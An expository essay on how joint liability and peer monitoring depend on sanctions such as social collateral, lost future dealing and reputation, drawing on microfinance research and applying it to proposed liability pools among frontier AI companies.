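# The Sanctions Behind Peer Monitoring: Social Collateral, Expulsion and Reputation, and What AI Companies Hold Over One Another

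## Why peer monitoring needs a sanction

Under joint liability, each member of a group must pay some or all of what another member fails to pay. Its best-known modern user is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lends small sums to poor villagers, most of them landless women with nothing a bank could seize. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) describes how the loans work. Five people from one village choose each other as a group, meet weekly and start saving. After several weeks, two of them get loans, which they repay in weekly instalments over a year. If those two pay on time, two more get loans, and so on. If any of the five defaults, none of them can borrow from Grameen again.

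Firms can set up a similar arrangement themselves, or a legislature can impose one. In a liability pool, a group of firms shares the cost of harm done by any one of them. If five companies that run hazardous plants split equally the damages from an accident at any of the five, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants, just as each Grameen borrower has a reason to care what the other four do with their money. Federal law puts the operators of American nuclear reactors in a pool broadly of this kind. Members of such groups tend to watch one another's conduct because they share the cost of failure. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, called this behavior peer monitoring.

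### Seeing, telling, punishing

Seeing a breach, telling the others about it, and making the offender worse off are separate jobs, though "watching" covers all three. Joint liability gives peers a motive to look for breaches but no power to punish offenders, which is easy to miss because the early theory assumed they already had that power.

In Stiglitz's model, two neighbours each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The bank can't tell which they chose, but the neighbours can, at no cost, because they live near each other. A borrower on her own may prefer the risky project, since the bank bears most of the loss if it fails. So the bank has each neighbour cosign the other's loan. Stiglitz shows that a small amount of this liability leaves both better off, because they stick with the safe project at larger loan sizes, which more than makes up for the extra risk each carries. This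 result depends on the neighbours being able to enforce the safe choice. In a footnote, Stiglitz takes it as reasonable that social sanctions would keep them cooperating, and he assumes that a cosigner who catches a cheat can "force" the reversal of the risky choice, for example through a contract that hands the cheat's returns to the bank. He adds that reporting might fail if both have taken the risky project, since either one who reports the other can expect to be reported in return.

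Ghatak and Guinnane worked out what happens without the assumption. A borrower in their model chooses how hard to work, and her effort sets the chance that her project succeeds. She repays only if it does succeed, so the interest charge acts like a tax on success, and she works less than she would with her own money. (Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.)

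The numbers in this example are illustrative, chosen to fit the paper's equations. A success is worth 10, effort costs 6 times the square of the chance of success, and the bank needs 2 back per loan on average. When the bank lends to a borrower alone, it charges 4 if she succeeds, and she chooses a one-in-two chance of success. Suppose she now has a partner, and each must pay an extra 2 if she succeeds and the other fails. The bank can cut its charge to 3. But the partner fails half the time, so a borrower who succeeds pays another 1 on average for her partner. Her average payment when she succeeds is still 4, so she again chooses a one-in-two chance. In the authors' words, "mere joint liability does not alleviate moral hazard".

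If the two partners could bind each other to a level of effort, they would both choose a chance of success of about 0.72, because each would then count what her failures cost the other. Without enforcement, each would do a little better by slipping to about 0.60 while her partner stayed at 0.72. In the model, she is deterred only if the chance that her partner sees the slip, multiplied by a social sanction, covers what she gains by slipping. The gain in this example is small (about 0.09), so a mild sanction would be enough, but there has to be one. The partner must also have a reason to monitor. Monitoring saves her about 0.17 here, so she won't do it if it costs more than that.

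Kugler and Oppes (2005), in *Collateral and Risk Sharing in Group Lending*, separate studies that credit lending groups with better monitoring from those that credit them with easier enforcement of penalties between people with close ties. Some field evidence suggests that a motive to monitor adds little by itself. Karlan and Giné, in *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, report an experiment in which a Philippine bank removed group liability from randomly selected lending groups. Three years later, default had not risen and the groups were larger. Because members had already screened one another, the experiment leaves open how much joint liability helps at the start. It does suggest that a lender with its own staff and penalties can prevent default about as well as peers can.

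### How large the loss has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats the decision to break a rule as an ordinary economic choice: a person offends if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a member of a group, this gives the deterrence condition:

p × L ≥ G

Here p is the chance that others catch and punish the member, L is the loss they impose, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

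In the five-plant example, one company can save $10 million a year by skipping a safety test, but skipping it raises expected accident damages by $30 million. On its own, the company would run the test. Sharing damages through the pool makes skipping profitable, because the company bears only a fifth of the extra damages, or $6 million. It gains $4 million by skipping, so G is 4, and the other four companies lose $6 million each.

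Suppose the other companies have a one-in-four chance of catching a company that skips the test. The loss they can impose, L, then has to be at least $16 million to offset the $4 million the company gains by skipping. If their worst sanction costs the company $12 million, the expected loss is only $3 million, and the company skips the test. Closer monitoring could fix that, since a one-in-three chance of being caught raises the expected loss to $4 million, which is just enough. But if their worst sanction costs $3 million, no amount of monitoring will help, because the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

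The formula is a first approximation, since it assumes that a company cares only about averages and that p and L substitute for each other perfectly. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of punishment affects behaviour more than changing its size, and adds that none of the prominent theories explained why. If that view holds for firms too, better detection deters somewhat more than the formula implies, though it still deters nothing when L is zero.

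L can come from four sources. The first is social penalties, such as reproach, gossip and snubs from neighbours or colleagues. The relationships at stake serve as a kind of security, called social collateral, which Besley and Coate built into a model of group lending in 1995. The second is lost future dealing, where others stop trading with the offender, who gives up next year's gains for this year's. The size of that loss depends on how much weight the offender puts on next year. The third is expulsion. An expelled member loses whatever it gets inside the group minus what it could get outside (its outside option), so a member with a good enough outside option may be glad to go. The fourth is lost standing, where third parties such as customers, lenders and insurers hear about the breach and offer the offender worse terms.

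### Who does the punishing

A large penalty L is useless if nobody will impose it. The threat is credible only if those who must punish are no worse off punishing than forgiving. Otherwise, the offender can work out in advance that they won't punish, and ignore the threat.

Suppose one of five companies skips its test. Disciplining it would cost $8 million in broken contracts and legal fees, and would get next year's test done, saving each of the other four $6 million. Together the four would spend $8 million to save $24 million, but a company acting alone would spend $8 million to save itself $6 million, so it would let the skipped test go unpunished. The four could split the cost at $2 million each, but each would rather leave the job to the other three.

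Researchers who study cooperation call this the second-order free-rider problem. Much of their work uses public goods games, in which players pay into a common pot that is shared equally, even with players who paid nothing. Punishing those players can keep contributions up. But *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* points out that punishers also bear a burden, including possible retaliation, so members who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how non-punishers then displace punishers over time, until so few punishers remain that the original free riders can return. Some of this work is about biological evolution, which companies don't undergo, but a company that keeps disciplining others to its own disadvantage while its competitors don't has an obvious reason to stop.

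Retaliating in kind can work between two parties. *When Punishment Pays* explains that it breaks down in larger groups because a member can't withdraw its cooperation from one offender without also hurting everyone else. If four companies answer one skipped test by skipping their own, the whole pool's expected bill goes up. The same paper notes that punishment is nonetheless widespread in human societies, so the free-rider argument is incomplete. People do punish even when it leaves them worse off, but the argument means we can't take that for granted.

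Group size also matters. Stiglitz observes that in a large group, each member would rather have someone else do the monitoring and face the resentment that reporting causes, and that each member's share of any one default is too small to care about. Ghatak and Guinnane say that Grameen settled on groups of five members by trial and error.

Being small and close-knit isn't enough, though, as a failed Irish experiment shows. From 1894, Irish reformers set up rural credit cooperatives modelled closely on German ones. The German cooperatives turned away some applicants, made cosigners pay, and occasionally expelled defaulters. The Irish ones, with few exceptions, failed. An Irish report of 1902 raised concerns about "mistaken kindness to unthrifty borrowers". Timothy O'Herlihy, a former secretary of one cooperative, thought neighbours would not force each other to repay, and wanted each cooperative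 to cover a wider area so that outsiders could take the blame. As Ghatak and Guinnane remark, this would have sacrificed the local knowledge that was the reason for having local cooperatives at all. Kindness probably wasn't the only cause of the failure. Much of the money came from a government that was unlikely to sue poor farmers, and borrowers had other tolerable sources of credit. But the Irish cooperatives are still a fair example of members who could monitor each other closely but were almost never willing to punish anyone.

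### When the bill is larger than the firm

Larger damages can replace these arrangements only up to the amount the offender can pay. A party that can't pay the full damages it owes is judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 or $1 million like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all he can lose. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and if it does build, it may spend too little on safety.

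How much care a party takes depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. In Shavell's model, a party with few enough assets then takes no care at all, and above that level care rises with wealth. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if its care fell short of the standard, so some parties that couldn't cover the full harm will still find it worth meeting the standard. Insurance may not solve the problem. If the man with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium goes on losses he would never have paid, so he may not buy it. If he does, and the insurer can't see how careful he is, he may take less care than before.

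If the company at fault pays first and the others in the pool cover only what it can't, the one-fifth dilution from the earlier example disappears. But the company may be judgment-proof. If it has $50 million, it loses $50 million whether the accident costs $500 million or $1 billion, and the other four pay the rest. The larger accident gives them more reason to watch the company but gives it no more reason to take care.

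A fine that the others try to collect after the accident has the same limit, since there is nothing left to take. A sanction imposed when someone discovers the skipped test avoids this limit, because the company is still in business and has contracts, a membership and a reputation to lose. Poor borrowers likewise have few or no assets from the start, so a bank can't impose financial penalties on them. But Ghatak and Guinnane argue in favour of lending groups that neighbours may be able to impose strong non-financial penalties with little effort.

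### Why the question now arises for AI companies

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have several of these problems at once. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, examines whether they would be judgment-proof after a catastrophe. He also notes that they are racing for market share, and that safety research costs a lot upfront and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. He argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" (after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania) would damage the whole industry's reputation. If he's right, the developers are already exposed to a shared loss without any agreement between them, and each has some reason to worry about the others' carelessness. Trout works at an AI insurance company, which may partly explain why he favours insurance. He prefers a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its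 policyholders, that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks, and he thinks one is unlikely to appear unless governments require it.

Other proposals would use liability law directly. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, with peer monitoring as a stated aim. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would impose strict liability on developers for catastrophic harm, described in its findings as too large for any single victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would authorize joint and several liability "across the AI value chain", which links a developer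 to the businesses that build on and deploy its models, not to its competitors.

A villager who punishes a friend loses something by it, while an AI company may gain customers when a rival gets into trouble. Punishment could therefore be easier for AI companies than it was for villagers in rural Ireland, though the possible gain also gives everyone a reason to doubt a company that accuses a rival.

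## Social collateral in lending groups

The models of Stiglitz and of Ghatak and Guinnane are about what borrowers do with the money after they receive it. Besley and Coate's *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (1995) starts later, after the harvest is in. Each borrower knows what she and her partner earned, and she has to decide whether to repay. Choosing not to repay when she could is called strategic default. Because nobody has to detect anything, the model is good for studying what a neighbour's disapproval adds to a bank's own penalties.

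### The repayment game

In Besley and Coate's model, two borrowers have one loan each, and each is liable for both. The bank can't force them to pay. If it doesn't receive the full amount for both loans, it penalises both borrowers, and a borrower who earned more suffers a larger penalty. Besley and Coate have in mind a mixture of seized income or property and unpleasantness, such as the bank hassling the defaulter and damaging her reputation. The penalty is always smaller than what the borrower earned.

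Each borrower first decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to put in her own share. If both do, the loans are settled. If neither does, the bank penalises both. If only one does, she can then either pay for both loans or take her money back and accept the penalty along with her partner.

Arnold, Reeder and Steger (2009), in *Microfinance and markets*, analyze a version in which the bank's penalty is a fixed fraction of the borrower's return. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose each borrower's return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independent of the other's, and the penalty is half her return. Repaying one loan costs a/2, where a rises with the interest rate. A borrower with an individual loan therefore repays if half her return is at least a/2, or equivalently if her return is at least a. She would repay two loans, at a cost of a, only if her return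 is at least 2a.

Let a be 0.2, so each loan costs 0.1 to repay, and call the borrowers Ana and Rosa. Ana had a bad season and earned 0.15. The penalty would cost her 0.075, less than the 0.1 repayment, so she doesn't want to pay.

The outcome now depends on how much Rosa earned. If she earned 0.5, the penalty would cost her 0.25, so she would rather pay 0.2 to settle both loans. The bank then gets all its money, including Ana's share, which Ana would not have paid on an individual loan. If Rosa earned 0.3, the penalty would cost her only 0.15. She would pay 0.1 to settle her own loan, but the bank doesn't offer her that option. Paying 0.2 for both loans is worse than taking the penalty, so she pays nothing. The bank would have recovered one of the two loans if it had lent individually, but with joint liability it recovers neither.

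### How often a partner helps or hurts

The chances of these outcomes follow directly from the set-up:

| What the two borrowers earned | What happens | Chance if a = 0.2 | Chance if a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both less than a | Both default | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| One less than a, the other between a and 2a | Both default, though one would have repaid an individual loan | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| One less than a, the other at least 2a | The higher earner pays for both | 0.24 | 0.16 |
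| Both at least a | The bank gets both loans back | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With individual loans, the repayment rate is 1 − a, which is 0.80 when a is 0.2 and 0.60 when a is 0.4. A group defaults with probability a² + 2a², so its repayment rate is 1 − 3a², or 0.88 when a is 0.2 and 0.52 when a is 0.4. When a is 0.2, lucky partners who pay for unlucky ones raise the repayment rate by 12 percentage points, and discouraged partners like Rosa lower it by 4. When a is 0.4, lucky partners raise it by 8 points and discouraged ones lower it by 16.

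In this example, group lending does better than individual lending as long as a is below one-third. Similarly, Besley and Coate found that, for returns of this kind and without social penalties, group lending can recover more money than individual lending when interest rates are low but recovers less when they are high.

A bad year has an effect like that of a high interest rate. If a drought halved every return while the cost of a loan stayed at 0.1, the borrowers would move from the 0.2 column to the 0.4 column. Something like this may have happened in Zimbabwe. *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* (Arnold, Reeder and Steger, 2013) cites a study by Bratton of credit schemes there in the early 1980s. Group borrowers repaid substantially better than individual borrowers in good times, but worse after the drought of 1982–83. The comparison with the game is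 rough, since a drought hits everyone at once and the borrowers in the example have independent luck.

Problems can also arise in the game when both borrowers did well. If each earned at least 2a, each would pay for both loans if she had to, so one of them can let the other pay. *Microcredit Games with Noisy Signals* (Kono 2013) reports repayment games in Vietnam in which joint liability did give players a motive to free-ride in this way. If both earned between a and 2a, each wants to pay only if she expects the other to pay too. Two borrowers who distrust each other could then both default, though both would be better off paying. Besley and Coate set this possibility aside because they assumed the borrowers would settle on the outcome that was better for both.

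### Adding social penalties

If Ana refuses to pay and Rosa is penalised as a result, Rosa has a grievance, and in Besley and Coate's model she can act on it. In Arnold and colleagues' version, a borrower who contributes her share penalises a partner who doesn't. If neither of them wanted to repay, there is no grievance and no social penalty.

The social penalty doesn't need to be large. If Ana earned 0.15, refusing to pay saves her 0.1 but costs her 0.075 in the bank's penalty, so any social penalty above 0.025 is enough to make her pay. The social penalty never has to exceed the cost of one loan, since that is the most a borrower can save by refusing.

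How much this raises repayment depends on what the reluctant partner can pay. If she has only her project's return, social penalties can make her pay if she earned at least a/2, the cost of one loan, but not if she earned less. The group's repayment rate becomes 1 − 2a². In Besley and Coate's own game, borrowers can always find the money, for instance by selling belongings, so a severe social penalty makes a reluctant partner pay whenever the other is willing. The group then defaults only if both earned less than a, and the rate becomes 1 − a².

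| Arrangement | Repayment rate | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual loans | 1 − a | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Group without social penalties | 1 − 3a² | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Group with social penalties, paying only out of returns | 1 − 2a² | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Group with severe social penalties, able to sell belongings | 1 − a² | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Social penalties raise repayment most when a is 0.4, because borrowers in Rosa's position are most common then. They don't raise repayment when both borrowers in a pair had a bad season, since neither wants the loans repaid.

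A higher repayment rate is good for the bank but doesn't always leave borrowers better off. In some of Arnold and colleagues' examples without social penalties, a bank could break even on group loans at a lower interest rate, yet borrowers would still prefer individual loans. This is because group defaults include people like Rosa, whose penalties are large since their returns were decent. In one example, the average penalty for a defaulting borrower is 1.26 with group loans and 0.95 with individual ones, when repaying would have cost about 1.2. When Arnold and colleagues tried a wide range of returns and penalties, borrowers preferred individual loans in nearly half of the cases where group loans had the lower break-even interest rate.

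Severe social penalties reverse that result, and borrowers then prefer the group loans. In the model, the penalties do borrowers no harm because the threat always works and nobody has to carry it out. In a real village, people misjudge each other and some threats fail, so relying on them presumably does more harm than it does in the model.

### What social collateral consists of

In the game, a social penalty is a number, but in a village it has to come from the borrower's relationships. Social collateral is the value of the relationships that a borrower stands to lose by defaulting on the group. She has it only if she values her relationships and the people in them would end or damage them over a default. Economists often use "social capital" for the relationships themselves. If everyone she knows would forgive her, a borrower can have a lot of social capital and put up very little social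 collateral.

De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016), in *Group lending without joint liability*, model a friendship that is worth an amount S to each friend over a lifetime and that either can credibly threaten to end for good. They simulate how borrowers fare with and without a joint liability clause in the loan contract. When a friendship is worth 10% of the loan, borrowers without the clause are about 32% worse off than borrowers with it. When it is worth 50% of the loan, the clause makes borrowers about 5% worse off.

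The group liability clause becomes a burden because people with that much at stake will bail each other out anyway. Without it, Rosa can pay for Ana when she can afford to, and when she can't, she can still repay her own loan. De Quidt and colleagues see a similar pattern in the Philippine experiment in which a bank dropped group liability. Repayment improved among borrowers with strong ties and worsened among those with weak ties.

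Daripa (2015), in *Enforcing Repayment*, points out that the threat to end a relationship is usually already being used to enforce something else. In his model, villagers insure each other. Those who have a good year share with those who have a bad one, and anyone who refuses loses the insurance from then on. If a bank relies on that same threat to secure its loans, a villager gains more by walking away but still loses only the insurance.

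Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a villager's future insurance is worth 100 to her. In a good year she could keep 70 by refusing to share, which is less than 100, so she shares, with 30 to spare. Now suppose she also owes 40 on a loan. If she defaults, the village will cut her off, so she may as well keep the 70 too. She would gain 110 and lose 100, so she defaults. Although the relationship is worth 100, it can secure a loan of only up to 30. Daripa adds that a lender who can't tell which villagers are in this position could damage the insurance arrangement itself.

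Likewise, if two firms each honour a contract mainly because the other could end it, that contract would be only weak security for a further promise about safety.

Daripa's argument is partly meant to explain a change at the Grameen Bank, which began moving from group liability to individual loans with compulsory savings in 2002 but kept its group meetings. Muhammad Yunus, the bank's founder, wrote that it no longer needed group solidarity for "the unpleasant task of putting unfriendly pressure on a friend".

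People outside the group can also impose a social penalty. Daripa assumes that a defaulter loses her dealings with the whole village, including people who never guaranteed her loan, in order to give social penalties their greatest possible strength. A borrower whose partners are near-strangers may still have a lot to lose if her customers and relatives hear that she defaulted. If nobody outside a group of friends would find out or care, a defaulter can lose only those friends.

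### Do defaulters lose relationships?

The best evidence comes from Peru. Karlan's *Social Connections and Group Banking* (2007) studies a programme in which the lender formed the groups at random, according to Ahlin and Townsend's *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* (2006). Borrowers usually pick their own partners, so close-knit groups may repay well only because reliable people choose each other. Random groups rule out that explanation.

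Arnold and colleagues report Karlan's finding that groups repaid better when their members lived closer together and when they were culturally more alike, on a score he constructed. He also found that remaining members were three to six times as likely to report that their friendship with someone who had left the group, their trust in her or their willingness to trade with her had worsened if she had left in default.

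That is fairly direct evidence that defaulting damages relationships, though a ratio like this doesn't show how many were damaged. Some of the quarrels may also have come before the default, since a borrower who has fallen out with her group has less reason to repay. And the members who reported the damage probably had to deal with the defaulter's debt, so their feelings may not match those of the wider village.

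Experiments in other countries point the same way. Cassar, Crowley and Wydick ran repayment games in South Africa and Armenia, and repayment was better in groups whose members were alike and trusted each other. Carpenter and Williams found that some borrowers in Paraguay would monitor each other and send negative messages even at a cost to themselves, which helps make the threat of punishment credible. Real repayment problems were also milder in groups whose members had monitored most in the experiment.

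### Friends as enforcers

Evidence from Thailand is harder to reconcile with the idea that closer ties make better enforcers. Ahlin and Townsend used a 1997 survey of 192 villages in a fairly prosperous region near Bangkok and in the poorer northeast. The lender was the Bank for Agriculture and Agricultural Cooperatives, a government bank that made smaller loans without land as security if the borrower's group guaranteed them. The leaders of 262 groups answered questions about their members, and 219 groups had complete enough data for the main analysis. A group counted as having repaid badly if the bank had ever raised its interest rate as a penalty for late payment, which had happened to 27% of the groups.

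Ahlin and Townsend measured cooperation among members by counting practices such as lending each other money, working for each other without pay, and arranging together to transport and sell crops, with separate counts for relatives and non-relatives. To measure sanctions, they used a household survey to find the share of loans in a village for which a defaulter would be unable to borrow from other lenders or would lose her reputation in the village.

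Thai groups in villages with stronger sanctions had better repayment records, especially in the northeast. But groups whose unrelated members shared more had worse records, and in one version of the analysis so did groups in which more members had a close relative in the group. Wydick's earlier study of Guatemalan groups had found little effect from social pressure like these village sanctions.

Ahlin and Townsend explain this by changing one assumption in Besley and Coate's game. Suppose Ana and Rosa are close enough to make any deal with each other and stick to it. Ana earned 0.12, Rosa earned 0.22, and each again owes the bank 0.1. Ana would save 0.04 by defaulting, since the bank's penalty would cost her only 0.06. Rosa would lose 0.01 by defaulting, since the penalty would cost her 0.11. If Rosa's only way to influence Ana were a harsh social penalty, both would repay. Because they can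 make a deal, Ana gives Rosa 0.02 and they both default. Ana then loses 0.08 and Rosa loses 0.09, less than the 0.1 each would have repaid.

Partners who can make such deals repay only when their combined penalties are at least as large as their combined debt. In the illustrative case, this requires combined returns of at least 2a, so the repayment rate is 1 − 2a². (This equals the rate for social penalties when borrowers can pay only out of their returns, but only by coincidence.) When a is 0.4, friends who make deals repay 68% of the time, compared with 52% for partners with no hold over each other and 84% for partners who can punish each other severely. Ahlin and Townsend show that, in general, cooperation lowers repayment if the social penalty would have been harsher than the loss a defaulter inflicts on her partner, and raises it if the penalty would have been milder.

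Ahlin and Townsend find something similar in a model adapted from Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane, in which a cosigner can punish a borrower for taking risks. If hurting the borrower by one dollar costs the cosigner less than a dollar, she will push the borrower to be more careful than would be best for the two of them together, because she ignores the harm to the borrower, which cooperating partners would count in full. This is why a friend can be a poor enforcer even when she sees everything and would lose money from a default. They also mention a simpler possibility, that people find it harder to punish their relatives.

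The bank loses when borrowers cooperate in this way, and accident victims could lose similarly in a liability pool. In the earlier example of five hazardous plants, a company saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, which raises expected damages by $30 million. Suppose the five companies have so few assets that they would pay only $8 million of that, or $1.6 million each, and victims would bear the rest. The company that skips the test gains $8.4 million and the other four together lose $6.4 million, so it could compensate them in full and still be $2 million ahead. Companies on good terms might well agree to that, while companies on bad terms might be more inclined to punish the one that skipped the test.

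Closer ties went with better repayment in Peru and worse repayment in Thailand, and the reason isn't clear. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that the two studies cover different ranges of closeness. In the average Thai group, nearly 60% of members had a close relative in the group, whereas a lender that forms groups at random will mostly put together people with few ties. A little closeness might then help repayment while a lot hurts it, though Ahlin and Townsend acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict this pattern.

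The Thai results are also mixed. Sharing among relatives went with better repayment once the analysis held sharing among non-relatives fixed, and groups that made farming decisions together also tended to have better records. The repayment measure covers a group's whole history, about ten years for a typical group, while the survey measured ties only in 1997. The ties were not randomly assigned, so sharing may go along with some other feature of a group that makes it pay late. To check whether the sharing resulted from past defaults, Ahlin and Townsend left out the roughly one in ten groups where a member had ever repaid for another. The negative link between repayment and sharing among non-relatives remained.

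Ahlin and Townsend's finding on sanctions held up when they allowed for the number of lenders in a village, which might have affected how easily lenders could act together against a defaulter. The finding was strongest where few people had access to a commercial bank, and poverty didn't by itself make sanctions matter more. Ahlin and Townsend take this to mean that informal penalties substitute for weak courts and missing banks. They also warn that a good repayment record may reflect harsher penalties than borrowers would choose.

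Their measure of sanctions covers refusals by other lenders and damage to a borrower's reputation in the village, which have little to do with friendship inside the group. A lender who turns away a known defaulter may simply be protecting his own money, and he doesn't have to be her friend or give up anything for her sake.

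## Loss of future dealing

A lender acting alone can punish a defaulter by refusing to deal with her again. A supplier can do the same to a customer who doesn't pay, and a company to a partner that breaks an agreement.

### What the lost future is worth

Suppose a company earns $5 million a year while another company deals with it, and would earn $3 million a year if the other stopped. The cut-off costs it $2 million a year, starting next year. A loss next year matters less than the same loss today, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives it. Next year's loss counts as 2δ today, the following year's as 2δ², and so on. The weights δ + δ² + δ³ + … add up to δ/(1−δ), so a permanent cut-off costs

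L = δ/(1−δ) × (value per period inside − value per period outside)

The deterrence condition then becomes p × δ/(1−δ) × (inside − outside) ≥ G. In the five-plant example, a company gained $4 million by skipping a safety test. The last column of this table gives the lowest chance of being caught that would deter it.

| Case | δ | Inside minus outside | L | Chance of being caught needed if G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
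| Patient, poor outside option | 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 22% |
| Patient, better outside option | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 89% |
| Impatient, poor outside option | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

In the second row, the company could earn $4.5 million elsewhere instead of $3 million. Its sales inside are the same, but the threat is only a quarter as strong. In the third row, the company loses as much each year as in the first, but hardly cares about any year after the next one.

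δ reflects both a company's patience and the chance that the dealings would have ended anyway, so a δ of 0.5 doesn't require extreme impatience. If a company puts a weight of 0.95 on next year and sees a 5% chance that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons, its δ is about 0.9. If it sees a 45% chance, perhaps because it may be sold or go bankrupt, its δ is about 0.52.

A shorter cut-off deters less. With a δ of 0.9 and a difference of 2, a company cut off for five years loses about 7.4 instead of 18, so it would need to face a 54% chance of being caught to be deterred from skipping the test.

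A lender with a queue of other applicants loses little by refusing a defaulter, and may save money if she is likely to default again, so its threat to refuse her is credible. A supplier with no other buyers has more to lose. If it earns 3 a year from a customer who once cheated it out of 4, cutting the customer off for good would cost the supplier 27 at a discount factor δ of 0.9. It would probably complain, accept partial compensation and carry on, so the threat of being cut off would do little to deter a customer who expects this.

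### Whether a debtor can do without credit

A lender usually can't seize much from a foreign government that refuses to pay. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) proposed that governments pay anyway because a country that defaults loses its reputation and with it the chance to borrow again. Countries value borrowing because it lets them spend steadily when their income is unsteady. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argued that the threat of losing future credit can't support any lending by itself.

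Suppose a country has borrowed 100 at 10% interest, and good and bad years are equally likely. In a good year the country pays its lenders 30, and in a bad year they lend it another 10. The lenders receive 10 a year on average, which is the interest on 100, and the country gets a kind of insurance against bad years.

When a good year comes and the country owes 30, it defaults and spends the 30 on an insurance contract from another foreign firm. The contract pays 13 if next year is good and 53 if it is bad. That averages 33, which is the 30 plus 10% interest, so the insurer is willing to sell it. Each year the country buys the same contract again for 30. After a good year it pays a net 17, instead of the 30 it would have owed on the loan. After a bad year it has 23 left over, instead of the 10 it would have received under the loan. The country is 13 better off in every year after the default,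 and no worse off in the year it defaults.

In the formula, the value inside minus the value outside is −13. The loss of future dealing therefore cannot deter default at any discount factor, and a patient country has more reason to default than an impatient one.

Bulow and Rogoff prove this for reputation loans in general. If such a loan ever leaves the country in debt, the debt must at some point be about as large, relative to the country's future income, as it will ever get. From then on, the country can default and use the money it owes to buy at least as much insurance as the loan provided. Lenders expect this, so they don't lend in the first place.

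The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The defaulter can still hold assets abroad, and its old creditors can't seize them.
- The firms that sell it insurance keep their promises, because courts in their own countries make them.
- Investors compete, so the country doesn't need any particular one.
- The insurance can depend on the same events as the loan did, such as a fall in the price of the country's exports.
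- Investors can see what the country produces and invests.

Economists who defended the reputation theory mostly attacked these assumptions. If foreign banks could also break their word, a country that defaulted would have nowhere safe to put its 30, and losing its lenders would hurt again. Another reply is that a default might damage other relationships. Bulow and Rogoff accept that a country could repay out of fear of a trade war, but then it can borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it. They treat the cost of switching lenders the same way and doubt that it is large. If a default makes investors suspect that the country's economy is weaker than it looks, they will charge more for insurance, and Bulow and Rogoff could only conjecture that their result still holds in that case.

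Bulow and Rogoff think countries repay because creditors have legal powers, such as obstructing a defaulter's trade or seizing its assets abroad. They cite historical studies that found a country's access to credit didn't seem to depend on whether it had repaid in the past, but did depend on the size of its trade and economy. However, creditors and their governments have often been reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade, which weakens this explanation. Creditors who would lose by carrying out a threat can also settle for less, and Bulow and Rogoff expect them to. They also note that lenders face a coordination problem, since a cut-off ends when the most impatient lender resumes lending and each has to guess how long the others will hold out.

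The theorem is most useful for judging who would be little harmed by losing future dealing. A poor farmer can't buy crop insurance on a competitive world market, so losing her only lender may be a disaster. A large company with cash in the bank and several possible suppliers is much more like the country in Bulow and Rogoff's model.

### Fingerprints in Malawi

The best test of how the threat of losing future loans affects poor borrowers comes from an experiment with paprika farmers in rural Malawi, described in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* (Giné, Goldberg and Yang, 2012). The lender, a government-owned company, tried to refuse new loans to people who had defaulted, but it had no reliable way to recognise them. Loan officers relied on memory, and half the officers in the study had been at their branch for two years or less. A defaulter could apply again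 under another name. The lender's managers believed this happened often, though the evidence was anecdotal.

The experiment covered 3,206 farmers in 214 clubs. All the farmers heard the same talk about credit histories, which said that defaulters would lose access to loans and that reliable borrowers could get bigger ones. In a randomly chosen half of the clubs, staff also took the farmers' fingerprints, then rescanned one member's thumb to show that the computer could find his name. Both halves faced the same threat, but the lender could carry it out far more reliably against the fingerprinted half.

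1,147 farmers took loans, worth about $117 each in seed, fertiliser and other supplies. Giné and colleagues used the repayment records of farmers who had not been fingerprinted to predict how well each borrower would repay. Among the fifth with the worst predictions, those who had not been fingerprinted had repaid an average of 66.7% of their loans two months after the due date, compared with 92.2% for those who had. Fingerprinting did not clearly improve repayment among the other four-fifths, most of whom repaid well anyway. Across all borrowers, it raised the share repaid on time by about 7 percentage points, but that estimate was only marginally significant.

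This is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts. A threat changes the conduct of people who were close to defaulting, but not of those who would have repaid anyway. Fingerprinting made the lender more likely to recognise defaulters and stopped them from coming back under a new name.

Giné and colleagues also looked at how the riskiest farmers repaid more. Those who were fingerprinted seem to have borrowed less and used more of the supplies on the paprika instead of selling or bartering them, although these estimates are imprecise. Loan officers didn't seem to remember which clubs had given fingerprints, so the lender's conduct doesn't explain the result. In practice, the lender also refused loans to individual defaulters instead of enforcing joint liability, so peers explain little or none of the result.

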